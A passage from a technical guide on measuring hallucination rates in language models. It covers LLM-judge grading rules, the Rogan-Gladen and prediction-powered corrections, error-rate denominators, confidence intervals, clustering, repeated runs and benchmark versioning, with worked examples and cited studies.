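In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much the grading rule matters. They collected answers to 300 questions from each of three small, older models without web search, 900 answers in total. A person marked an answer as wrong only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific detail. Seven judges then graded the answers under different rules. Under the reference rule, they were to flag any claim that the reference didn't support,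 and under the factual rule, only contradictions and false details.

The table shows the results for Mistral-7B's 300 answers, of which the person marked 153 as wrong.

| Judge | Reference rule: error-free answers flagged (of 147) | Reference rule: wrong answers missed (of 153) | Factual rule: error-free answers flagged (of 147) | Factual rule: wrong answers missed (of 153) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
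| GPT-5.4 | 144 | 0 | 40 | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 117 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 | 18 | 24 | 20 |

GPT-5.4 flagged nearly everything under the reference rule. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar results under both rules, so the judge's capability doesn't fully explain the difference. True extra details seem to explain much of the problem. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from answers, the share of error-free answers flagged under the reference rule fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

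Older automatic methods made opposite errors on the same answers. A model that checks whether the reference implies the answer flagged 138 of the 147 error-free answers as wrong. ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference, missed 83 of the 153 wrong answers even at its best threshold.

The reference rule still suits summaries, but not closed-book questions with one-word reference answers. However, GPT-5-mini missed 24 wrong answers under the factual rule, compared with two under the reference rule.

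#### Why agreement is not enough

Some model judges now agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested this on 908 criticisms of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 85.8% of the time.

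A judge's agreement rate combines false alarms and missed errors in one number, so to correct an error rate, the tester needs to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let T be the true error rate, F the share of claims that the judge flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the wrong claims and, by mistake, a share 1 − Sp of the error-free ones:

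F = T × Se + (1 − T) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain T gives F = T × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp). Solving for T gives the correction:

T = (F + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening, where tests also miss some cases and raise some false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They count a correct answer as the positive result, while this section counts an error as positive, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped in their paper. The formula works only if Se + Sp is greater than 1, meaning the judge does better than chance.

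Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If it flags 20% of claims, the corrected rate is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 17.6%. If it flags 6%, the corrected rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.85, or 1.2%.

The second result is easier to follow in whole numbers. If none of a model's 1,000 claims were wrong, this judge would flag about 50 of them. Each wrong claim adds 0.85 flags on average, because the judge flags a wrong claim with probability 0.90 and a correct one with probability 0.05. The ten extra flags in a total of 60 therefore suggest about 12 wrong claims.

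For this judge, the flagged rate is too high when less than a third of claims are wrong and too low when more than a third are. Most error rates a tester wants to measure are probably well below a third, so false alarms are usually a bigger problem than missed errors.

The corrected rate also depends heavily on the exact specificity. This table keeps the sensitivity at 0.90.

| Specificity | Corrected rate if 20% flagged | Corrected rate if 6% flagged |
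|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 15.7% | Below zero |
| 0.94 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.96 | 18.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.97 | 19.5% | 3.4% |

A tester rarely knows the specificity this precisely. If the judge passes 190 of 200 error-free claims in a calibration sample, the estimated specificity is 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.92 to 0.98. That uncertainty matters little if the judge flags 20% of claims, but if it flags 6%, the true error rate could be anywhere from zero to more than 4%.

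### An interval for the corrected rate

Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes the uncertainty from both the test and the calibration sample. With an error as the positive result, the variance of the corrected rate is:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of claims that only the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of error-free and wrong claims in the calibration sample. The three terms come from the flagged rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. The 95% interval is roughly T ± 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for limited samples, such as by adding one success and one failure to each calibration count, and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%.

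In a hypothetical test, the judge grades 2,000 claims. The calibration sample has 100 wrong claims, of which the judge flags 90, and 200 error-free claims, of which it passes 190. After adjusting for the judge's errors, a flagged rate of 20% gives an interval of 13.5% to 21.3% for the true error rate. A flagged rate of 6% gives 0% to 4.5%, so the test can't show whether the model makes any errors.

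About 90% of the variance in the second case comes from the specificity. Having the judge grade ten times as many claims would lower the upper limit only from 4.5% to 4.2%. Having people grade ten times as many error-free claims would lower it to 2.9%.

Lee and colleagues checked the method in simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Intervals based on the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, except where the judge's two kinds of mistakes cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

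The correction treats the human grades as the truth, so it estimates what the human graders would have found, including their mistakes. That assumption is only approximately right, since Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 29 of the 300 answers they both graded.

### More than two verdicts

A judge that has to distinguish fabricated claims from misattributed citations can confuse one error with the other. Unlike a single sensitivity and specificity, a confusion matrix can describe this, because it gives the probability of each verdict for each true class.

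| True class | Judge says correct | Judge says fabricated | Judge says misattributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (80%) | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Fabricated (5%) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Misattributed (15%) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Reported rate | 77.75% | 7.8% | 14.45% |

Each reported rate adds up the contributions from its column:

reported fabricated = 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.8% + 4.0% + 3.0% = 7.8%

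The judge overstates the fabrication rate by more than half, mainly because it labels a fifth of the misattributed citations as fabricated. The reported misattribution rate is close to the true 15% only because the judge's errors nearly cancel out.

To correct the rates, the tester treats the three true rates as unknowns and solves the three equations given by the columns, which recovers 80%, 5% and 15%. This is the same as inverting the confusion matrix. With only two classes, it gives the Rogan-Gladen formula.

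Merging the other two classes and using the simpler formula for fabrication alone gives the right rate for the original model, but not for one that misattributes fewer citations. The judge correctly treats 96% of the original model's non-fabricated claims as not fabricated, so the corrected rate is (0.078 + 0.96 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.96 − 1), or 5%. Suppose a second model also fabricates 5% of its claims but misattributes only 5%. The judge labels 5.9% of its claims as fabricated, and the same formula gives 2.5%, half the true rate, because the 96% specificity was right only for a model that misattributes many of its citations. The full matrix gives 5% for both models.

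The matrix needs more calibration data, because people have to find enough examples of each class. If the sample in this example contains 60 misattributed citations, the judge will label about 12 of them fabricated on average. If by chance it labels only nine as fabricated and three more than expected as misattributed, the corrected fabrication rate becomes 6.2% instead of 5%. Lee and colleagues recommend merging rare classes that have too few examples.

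In their simulation with six grades, the judge avoided extreme grades, so it put 312 of 1,000 items in a class that really had 250. The correction reduced this to 265. For another class, which really had 300 items, the judge's estimate was 22 too high and the corrected estimate was 20 too low. The corrected estimates also varied much more between repetitions than the uncorrected ones.

Claims end up in the wrong class in real data too. In *Peerify*, people called 107 of 300 claims "partially supported", while the largely automated labels put 117 in that class. People had called 15 of those 117 either fully supported or not supported. A judge working alone would probably make more of these errors, because a person had already settled the disagreements between the two models that produced the labels.

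### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People grade a random sample of the tested model's claims, and the judge grades both that sample and the rest of the test:

estimate = flagged rate in the test − (flagged rate in the sample − human error rate in the sample)

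In an invented example, the judge flags 6% of 2,000 test claims as errors. In a random sample of 300, it flags 21 claims (7%), while people find six errors (2%). The judge overstates the error rate in the sample by five points, so subtracting five points from 6% gives a corrected estimate of 1%.

A tuned version controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

estimate = human error rate in the sample + w × (flagged rate in the test − flagged rate in the sample)

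Setting the weight w to 1 gives the ordinary version of the estimate, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. The tester chooses the weight that gives the smallest variance. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and a flagged rate of 6%, only about 18% of the flags are real errors, so the judge contributes little and the best weight is about 0.15. The estimate in the example is then 2% − 0.15 × 1%, or 1.85%.

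In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbots. They used 10% of each set, or fewer than 50 comparisons, as the calibration sample. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned version, 35 to 44 with the ordinary one, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is so wide as to be practically useless. The judges were poor, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46. This affects Rogan-Gladen most because it divides by that sum minus 1, which is a small number here.

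However, prediction-powered inference relies on a random sample. Suppose a tester fills half the calibration sample with wrong claims to learn more about missed errors. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would flag 47.5% of that sample, when 50% is wrong, so it would seem to understate the error rate by 2.5 points. Adding those points to a flagged rate of 6% gives 8.5%, although the true rate is 1.2%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, since sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many errors the sample contains.

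The tuned version is better for a random sample of one model's answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction is useful if the tester has deliberately added errors to the sample.

### How many claims people need to grade

The number depends mostly on how common errors are. The table uses the variance formulas from Lee and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues, with 95% intervals and a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It assumes that people grade a random sample and that the judge grades so many claims that the exact count no longer matters.

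| Method | True rate 1.2%, to within 1 point | True rate 17.6%, to within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, no judge | About 450 claims | About 620 |
| Rogan-Gladen | About 2,550 | About 325 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | About 380 | About 210 |

The judge saves a lot of human grading when errors are common. When they are rare, Rogan-Gladen needs over five times as many human grades as grading without the judge, and even the tuned method saves only about 15%. Real samples should be larger than these because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

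Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge with the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human grading alone. For the judge in the table, it holds only if more than about 8% of claims are wrong. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier set. Many current models may have fabrication rates below 8% on some tasks, so a tester should check whether the condition holds before paying for a large calibration sample.

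If the tester can choose the mix of claims, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten wrong claims and ten error-free ones, and using the results to decide the mix for the rest. For the judge in these examples, their rule gives about three error-free claims for each wrong one when the judge flags 20% of claims, and about 11 when it flags 6%.

It can be hard to find enough wrong claims to measure the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of wrong claims it flags. The tester can't use only claims the judge flagged, because that sample would leave out every error the judge missed and make its sensitivity look perfect. Planting errors is quicker, but if they are easier to spot than natural ones, the sensitivity will also look too high.

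### Why each model needs its own sample

Sharing one calibration sample across all the models would save a lot of work. Lee and colleagues' method allows this if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, but Valjakka and colleagues' counts suggest that they often differ. The table gives both rates for GPT-5-mini as the judge, under the factual rule and on the same 300 questions.

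| Answers from | Wrong answers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 82% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 84% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 84% | 78% |

The judge raised far more false alarms on Mistral's answers than on Gemma's, perhaps because Mistral's were longer. It flagged 53.7% of Mistral's answers, close to the true rate of 51.0%. Correcting that figure with the judge's sensitivity and specificity on Gemma's answers would raise it to 63.1%, much further from the true rate.

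*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a comparison ranked two models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small older models, answered multiple-choice biology questions from the MMLU-Pro test. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. According to the answer key, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a 4.8-point lead for Gemma.

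| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, sample from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate samples | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

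The uncorrected scores already wrongly put Qwen ahead, and using a sample of Qwen's answers to correct both models' scores made the error much larger. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and a sample of Qwen's answers can't show how often the judge rejected correct answers from Gemma.

Sharing a sample also can't fix the direction of a comparison. Subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels the specificity term in the numerators, so the corrected gap is the uncorrected gap divided by Se + Sp − 1. For Mistral Large on Qwen's answers, that divisor was about 0.38, so the correction made a gap in the wrong direction 2.6 times as large. The interval excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the result.

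Separate samples helped but didn't solve the problem. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, with the same number of human labels as the shared sample, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by about nine or ten points. On Gemma's answers, Se + Sp − 1 was only 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other, so both judges did little better than chance.

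Fiedler recommends reporting Se + Sp − 1 for each model, and the difference between models with an interval. In biology, the interval excluded zero for both judges, which would have been a clear warning. But an interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing a sample between models. On mathematics questions, the intervals included zero, yet estimates from the shared sample put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate samples put Gemma less than one point behind, with intervals that included zero.

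If the tester replaces the judge, the human grades can be reused, but the new judge has to grade the same samples because the old judge's sensitivity and specificity no longer apply.

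## From labels to rates for each task

To turn each error count into a rate, a tester should divide it by the number of cases in which that error could have occurred. The table applies this rule to an invented test in which a model with web search writes 200 answers to research questions.

| Error | Count | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claim | 150 | 3,000 checkable claims | 5.0% |
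| Non-existent reference | 16 | 3,200 citations | 0.5% |
| Misattributed citation | 240 | 2,400 correct claims with a citation | 10.0% |
| Mislabelled provenance | 72 | 600 claims with a label that graders can check | 12.0% |

Only a correct claim can have a misattributed citation, so the misattribution rate should exclude fabricated claims from its denominator. Suppose another model cites a source for each of its 3,000 claims, fabricates half of the claims and misattributes 10% of the rest. Dividing its 150 misattributed claims by all 3,000 would give 5% instead of 10%, so fabricating claims would make its citations look more accurate. A claim with several citations counts once, and it counts as misattributed if any of them points to a real work that doesn't support the claim.

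Dividing the 72 wrong labels by all 3,000 claims would give 2.4%, which looks low mainly because most of the claims have no label. A model could also lower its error rate for citations or labels by attaching them only to the easiest claims, which is another reason to report how many correct claims lack them.

The share of answers that contain an error can be much higher than the share of claims that are wrong. In the invented test, 5% of claims are fabricated, but these 150 claims appear in 60 of the 200 answers, or 30%. If each of the 15 claims in an answer had an independent 5% chance of being fabricated, 54% of answers would contain at least one. The actual share is lower because the fabricated claims are concentrated in fewer answers, so a reader can't calculate one rate from the other.

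The share of answers containing a fabrication matters most to someone who will rely on a whole answer, but longer answers score worse on it. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being fabricated, 14% of three-claim answers would contain a fabrication, compared with 5% of one-claim answers. The rate per claim can instead favour longer answers, because a model can lower it by adding safe, obvious claims.

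### Three rates from the same 1,000 questions

Even for short questions with one claim per answer, a model's error rate depends on whether the denominator includes abstentions. In the following example, two invented models are given the same 1,000 questions.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 800 |
| Wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Abstained | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 10% |
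| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers that were not correct | 25% | 50% |

A user can use the first rate, which is the same for both models, to estimate how many wrong answers to expect from a batch of questions. The second rate is the chance that an attempted answer is wrong, and it is lower for Model 2. It is also the fabrication rate per claim, since each attempt makes one claim. The third, which Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate, may help a developer who wants to reduce guessing, but a user can't apply it to a particular answer without knowing whether that answer is right. Most users would be better off with Model 2, which gives 200 more right answers and the same number of wrong ones, even though its third rate is twice as high.

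Other tests use the same name but not always the same denominator. *KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves abstentions out of the denominator of its main check. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, divides by all incorrect responses, including refusals, much as Artificial Analysis does.

Journalists can easily confuse the denominators. DeepLearning.AI's news item *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which would add up to 142% of the answers. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the model got about 40% of all the questions wrong.

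A fall in the error rate may hide a loss of right answers, as Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *MISLEADQA*. A report can avoid this confusion by giving the numbers of right, wrong and abstained responses. Their test has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with the option "Insufficient information". The model also receives a passage that may mislead it. One question, for example, asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25, and the passage correctly states that it was $5.15 a year later.

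The tests covered six small open models without web search. On questions that a model had answered correctly without a passage, a true passage of this kind led it to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, averaged over the models. Instructing the models to use only passages that apply to the question, and otherwise to abstain, cut this to 15.1%. But abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%, and right answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. The models were mostly following the instruction, but reporting only the drop in wrong answers would make it look like a clear improvement.

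### Why tasks need separate rates

An overall rate for several tasks can be far from the rate for each one. In Alrajeh's test of legal citations, run in July 2026 without web search, the three models fabricated citations in 20% to 26% of their responses overall. The range was 0% to 8% for questions on the GDPR and 38% to 53% for questions on the Saudi law. A compliance officer who saw only the overall rate would badly underestimate the risk for questions on the Saudi law. Results vary even more in MisleadQA, where true but inapplicable passages misled the models on 7.6% of questions about places in one source and 73.6% of questions about people or things that share a name.

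A pooled rate can also change when the rate on each task stays the same. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims in closed-book answers, 20% of them fabricated, and 1,000 claims in summaries, 2% of them fabricated. The pooled rate is 220 out of 2,000, or 11%. A new version has the same error rate on each task but writes summaries three times as long. Its summaries now contain 3,000 claims, 60 of them fabricated, and the pooled rate falls to 260 out of 4,000, or 6.5%.

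The test set was the same both times, so fixing the items doesn't prevent this. If readers need one overall figure, the tester can average the task rates using weights chosen in advance. With equal weights, both versions score 11%.

### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

A test asks only some of the questions that people could ask, so its error rate is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set. For an error rate p on n independent questions, the standard error is:

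standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 100 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%.

This formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the rate each time, fails in the same way, because samples drawn from responses without errors can't contain any. Alrajeh used the bootstrap and reported an interval of 0% to 0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the GDPR. The model had given fewer than 30 responses, none of them fabricated.

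When a test finds no errors, the rule of three gives an approximate upper bound on the true error rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 trials without an error, and about 10% after 29. To show that fewer than 0.5% of a model's references are non-existent, a tester would need about 600 independent references without an error.

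### Claims that share an answer

Because claims from the same answer or conversation tend to be right or wrong together, a grader learns less from them than from the same number of claims in separate conversations. With m claims per conversation and a correlation r between their errors, the effective sample size is:

effective claims = total claims ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 15 claims per conversation and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 3.8, so HalluHard's 1,500 claims per subject give about as much information as 395 independent claims. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had an error rate of 29.6% on research questions, and the margin of error for that rate grows from 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points.

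It is therefore usually better to grade fewer claims from each conversation and include more conversations. Five claims from each of 300 conversations would also total 1,500, but they would give as much information as about 833 independent claims. Running more conversations costs more, but the number of claims to grade stays the same.

The correlation between answers to related questions varies widely between tests, so testers should measure it where they can. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for related questions, using results from Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the ordinary standard error was too small by a factor of three. On RACE-H, another reading test, the difference was only 10%.

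A tester can also allow for clustering without estimating a correlation, by bootstrapping whole groups of related items. Wang and colleagues did this with 489 source clusters. Questions about the same state's minimum wage share a cluster, as do questions derived from the same original question. They also tried 132 larger groups, which join clusters that share documents or sources for the wrong options.

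| Result, in percentage points | Estimate | Interval with 489 clusters | Interval with 132 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more often false passages misled models than true but inapplicable ones | 46.1 | 41.9 to 50.0 | 30.0 to 57.1 |
| Extra errors when a true but inapplicable passage came before the correct one, not after | 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.0 to 3.0 |

The first row uses 97.5% intervals and the second uses 95%. The first result's interval still excludes zero, although it becomes more than three times as wide. The second result's interval now includes zero, with a lower end just below zero before rounding. The wider intervals are rough, since all 400 minimum-wage questions fall into a single group. Still, the choice of groups can decide whether an effect seems real, so a report should describe the groups and say how many there are.

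Clustering weakens the rule of three as well. With no errors in 300 claims from 20 answers, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% if the claims are independent, but nearly 4% if the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.2. The tester can't estimate this correlation from a sample with no errors, so a cautious alternative is to count answers instead of claims, which gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 15%.

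None of these intervals includes uncertainty about the grading. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) corrected standard errors to account for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. The ordinary standard errors in his two applications were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Testing more answers makes this problem worse, because the interval shrinks around a figure that still depends on the judge.

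### Repeated runs

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Rewording a question can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues examined questions that a model answered correctly under some wordings but not others. For the typical question of this kind, a Gemma model answered only 17% of the variants correctly, and a Llama model 13%. A single run would usually suggest that the model couldn't answer the question.

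Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. In an example by Miller with questions evenly spread from very easy to very hard, six runs make the confidence interval a third narrower, and unlimited runs make it only 42% narrower. A tester can't count six answers to one question as six questions, because the answers form a cluster. Setting the model to its least random mode isn't a good alternative, because it changes the behaviour being tested.

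Some users need to know whether a model gets a question right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind built to measure this. The test has 544 easy questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Most questions include an image, and the models have no web search or other tools.

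Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four of those runs, drawn at random, would all be right. A question with five right answers out of six scores one in three, because most draws of four include the wrong answer. Multiplying the scores of the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16. The table shows the results published in November 2026 for five of the 18 models, at the highest effort setting tested.

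| Model | Single answers right | Four out of four on one question | 16 out of 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% ± 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% ± 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% ± 7.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% ± 6.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra gets all 16 right in 92.4% of families. If its errors were independent, it would do so in only about 70%. It does better because it tends to fail the same few questions every time, so repeating a question hardly lowers its score. GPT-6 Luna is much less consistent from run to run. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right.

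The family score is easy to misread as an error rate for questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong. One in thirteen is the failure rate for families, each of which requires 16 right answers. The model gets 2.2% of single answers wrong, or about one in 45.

These rates don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. They also don't measure fabrication specifically, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The statistical methods are still useful for other tests. Kelly and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole families. When a model never failed a whole family, they used the Wilson interval, which doesn't shrink to zero. With no failures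 in 136 families, its upper limit is a failure rate of 2.7%. Within families, the correlation between errors was 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. That makes the 0.2 assumed for HalluHard plausible, although claims in one conversation may be more closely related than variants of a question.

A report should also state the effort settings. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's family score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed.

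### A reporting table

The table below shows results for an invented model, tested at high effort from 1 to 3 December 2026 on version 1.0 of an invented test set. The main figures come from the first run. People graded every claim. If a model had graded them, the report would also need to name that model and give its sensitivity, its specificity and the corrected rates.

Brackets show 95% intervals, calculated by Wilson's method with an assumed correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer. No non-existent references were found, so the upper bound on their rate comes from applying the rule of three to the 150 answers. A fuller version would split the wrong labels into upgrades and downgrades, each with its own denominator.

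| | Closed-book questions | Answers from supplied documents | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Off | Off | On |
| Items | 1,000 | 160 | 220 |
| Abstentions | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Fabricated claims, of checkable claims | 100 of 900: 11.1% (9.2–13.3%) | 24 of 1,200: 2.0% (1.1–3.6%) | 150 of 3,000: 5.0% (3.7–6.8%) |
| Answers with a fabricated claim | 100 of 900: 11.1% (9.2–13.3%) | 14 of 150: 9.3% (5.6–15.1%) | 60 of 200: 30.0% (24.1–36.7%) |
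| Non-existent references, of citations | No citations requested | 0 of 1,200: 0% (up to 2.0%) | 16 of 3,200: 0.5% (0.2–1.3%) |
| Misattributed citations, of correct cited claims | No citations requested | 23 of 1,150: 2.0% (1.1–3.7%) | 240 of 2,400: 10.0% (8.1–12.4%) |
| Correct claims without a citation | No citations requested | 26 of 1,176: 2.2% | 450 of 2,850: 15.8% |
| Mislabelled provenance, of labelled claims | No labels requested | 18 of 300: 6.0% (3.7–9.7%) | 72 of 600: 12.0% (9.3–15.4%) |
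| Fabrication rate per claim in two further runs | 10.4%, 11.7% | 1.7%, 2.4% | 4.6%, 5.7% |

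## Keeping a fixed test set valid

The reporting table lists version 1.0 of its test set because the rates hold only for that version. If the tester later corrects a reference answer or removes an easy question, an unchanged model can get a different score. Testers therefore need to record exactly what each version contains. They also need to watch for problems that can make a set misleading even if nobody edits it: wrong reference answers, facts that change, leakage into training data, and saturation (questions that have become too easy to show differences between models).

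### What belongs to a version

A version includes everything that can change a score apart from the model itself:

- the questions, word for word
- saved copies of the source documents, because web pages change and disappear
- the reference answers, with their acceptable citations and provenance labels
- the grading rules, including the judge's version and instructions
- the prompt around each question, including any advice about abstaining, and the search setting

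The tester numbers each version of the test set and publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every file, so anyone with a copy can check that it matches the file the tester used. A change log lists each altered item with its old and new entries, the evidence for the change, the date and who made the decision.

Even a small correction to the test set should create a new version. If the tester corrected an answer without changing the version number, two reports could cite the same version but use different answers for grading.

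The tester can regrade stored responses after changing a reference answer or a grading rule, which is a good reason to keep them all. The models have to answer again if a question, document or prompt changes.

### A word-sense benchmark as an example

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set with unusually thorough records. The task is to choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. The test set doesn't measure fabrication, but the same record-keeping would work for one that does.

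Their set, lexEN, corrects an earlier one with 4,917 items:

1. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item. If at least six disputed the existing label, the item went to review. This selected 363 items.
2. Three professional lexicographers independently chose a sense for each of these items or reported that they couldn't answer. They didn't know which sense was the existing label or which one the models preferred.
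3. If at least two chose the same sense, that became the label. Otherwise, the team removed the item.

The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, leaving 4,861. The records include all three reviewers' choices for every changed label. The team never edits the published file, so a further correction would appear as lexEN-v2 with its own hash, and version 1 would stay available.

Each prompt has a permanent identifier, and any change to the prompt's wording creates a new identifier. For each run, the software stores the model version, the date, the prompt identifier, the hash of the test set and every raw reply. An automatic check regrades the stored replies whenever someone changes the software, and fails if the result differs from the published score.

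Because the answers were stored, Philippov and colleagues could also grade the same set against three generations of labels. The table gives accuracy on the 4,861 items in mid-2026. The systems chose from a supplied list of senses, and no web search was reported. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 297 items that Claude Fable 5's safety filter had blocked.

| System | Original labels | Labels corrected in 2022 | lexEN labels |
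|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH, a specialised system | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |

SANDWiCH scores highest with the original labels and trails GPT-5.5 by about ten points with the newest ones, although no answer changed. Part of that gap could come from the review, which could change a label only where GPT-5.5 disputed it. But Claude Fable 5, released after the selection, gained 3.3 points from the last correction, close to GPT-5.5's 3.8. The review therefore doesn't seem to have favoured GPT-5.5 much over other language models, though it may have favoured language models in general.

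### Wrong reference answers

SimpleQA is an older set of 4,326 short closed-book questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer. They then had a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. The grader was mistaken in 15 cases, and in 13 the third person had given an incomplete answer or misread a source. The other 28 revealed faults in the questions or reference answers, so Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the set had such faults.

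Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Others had more than one right answer, as with John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which was on show at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Reputable sources disagreed on some facts, including when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

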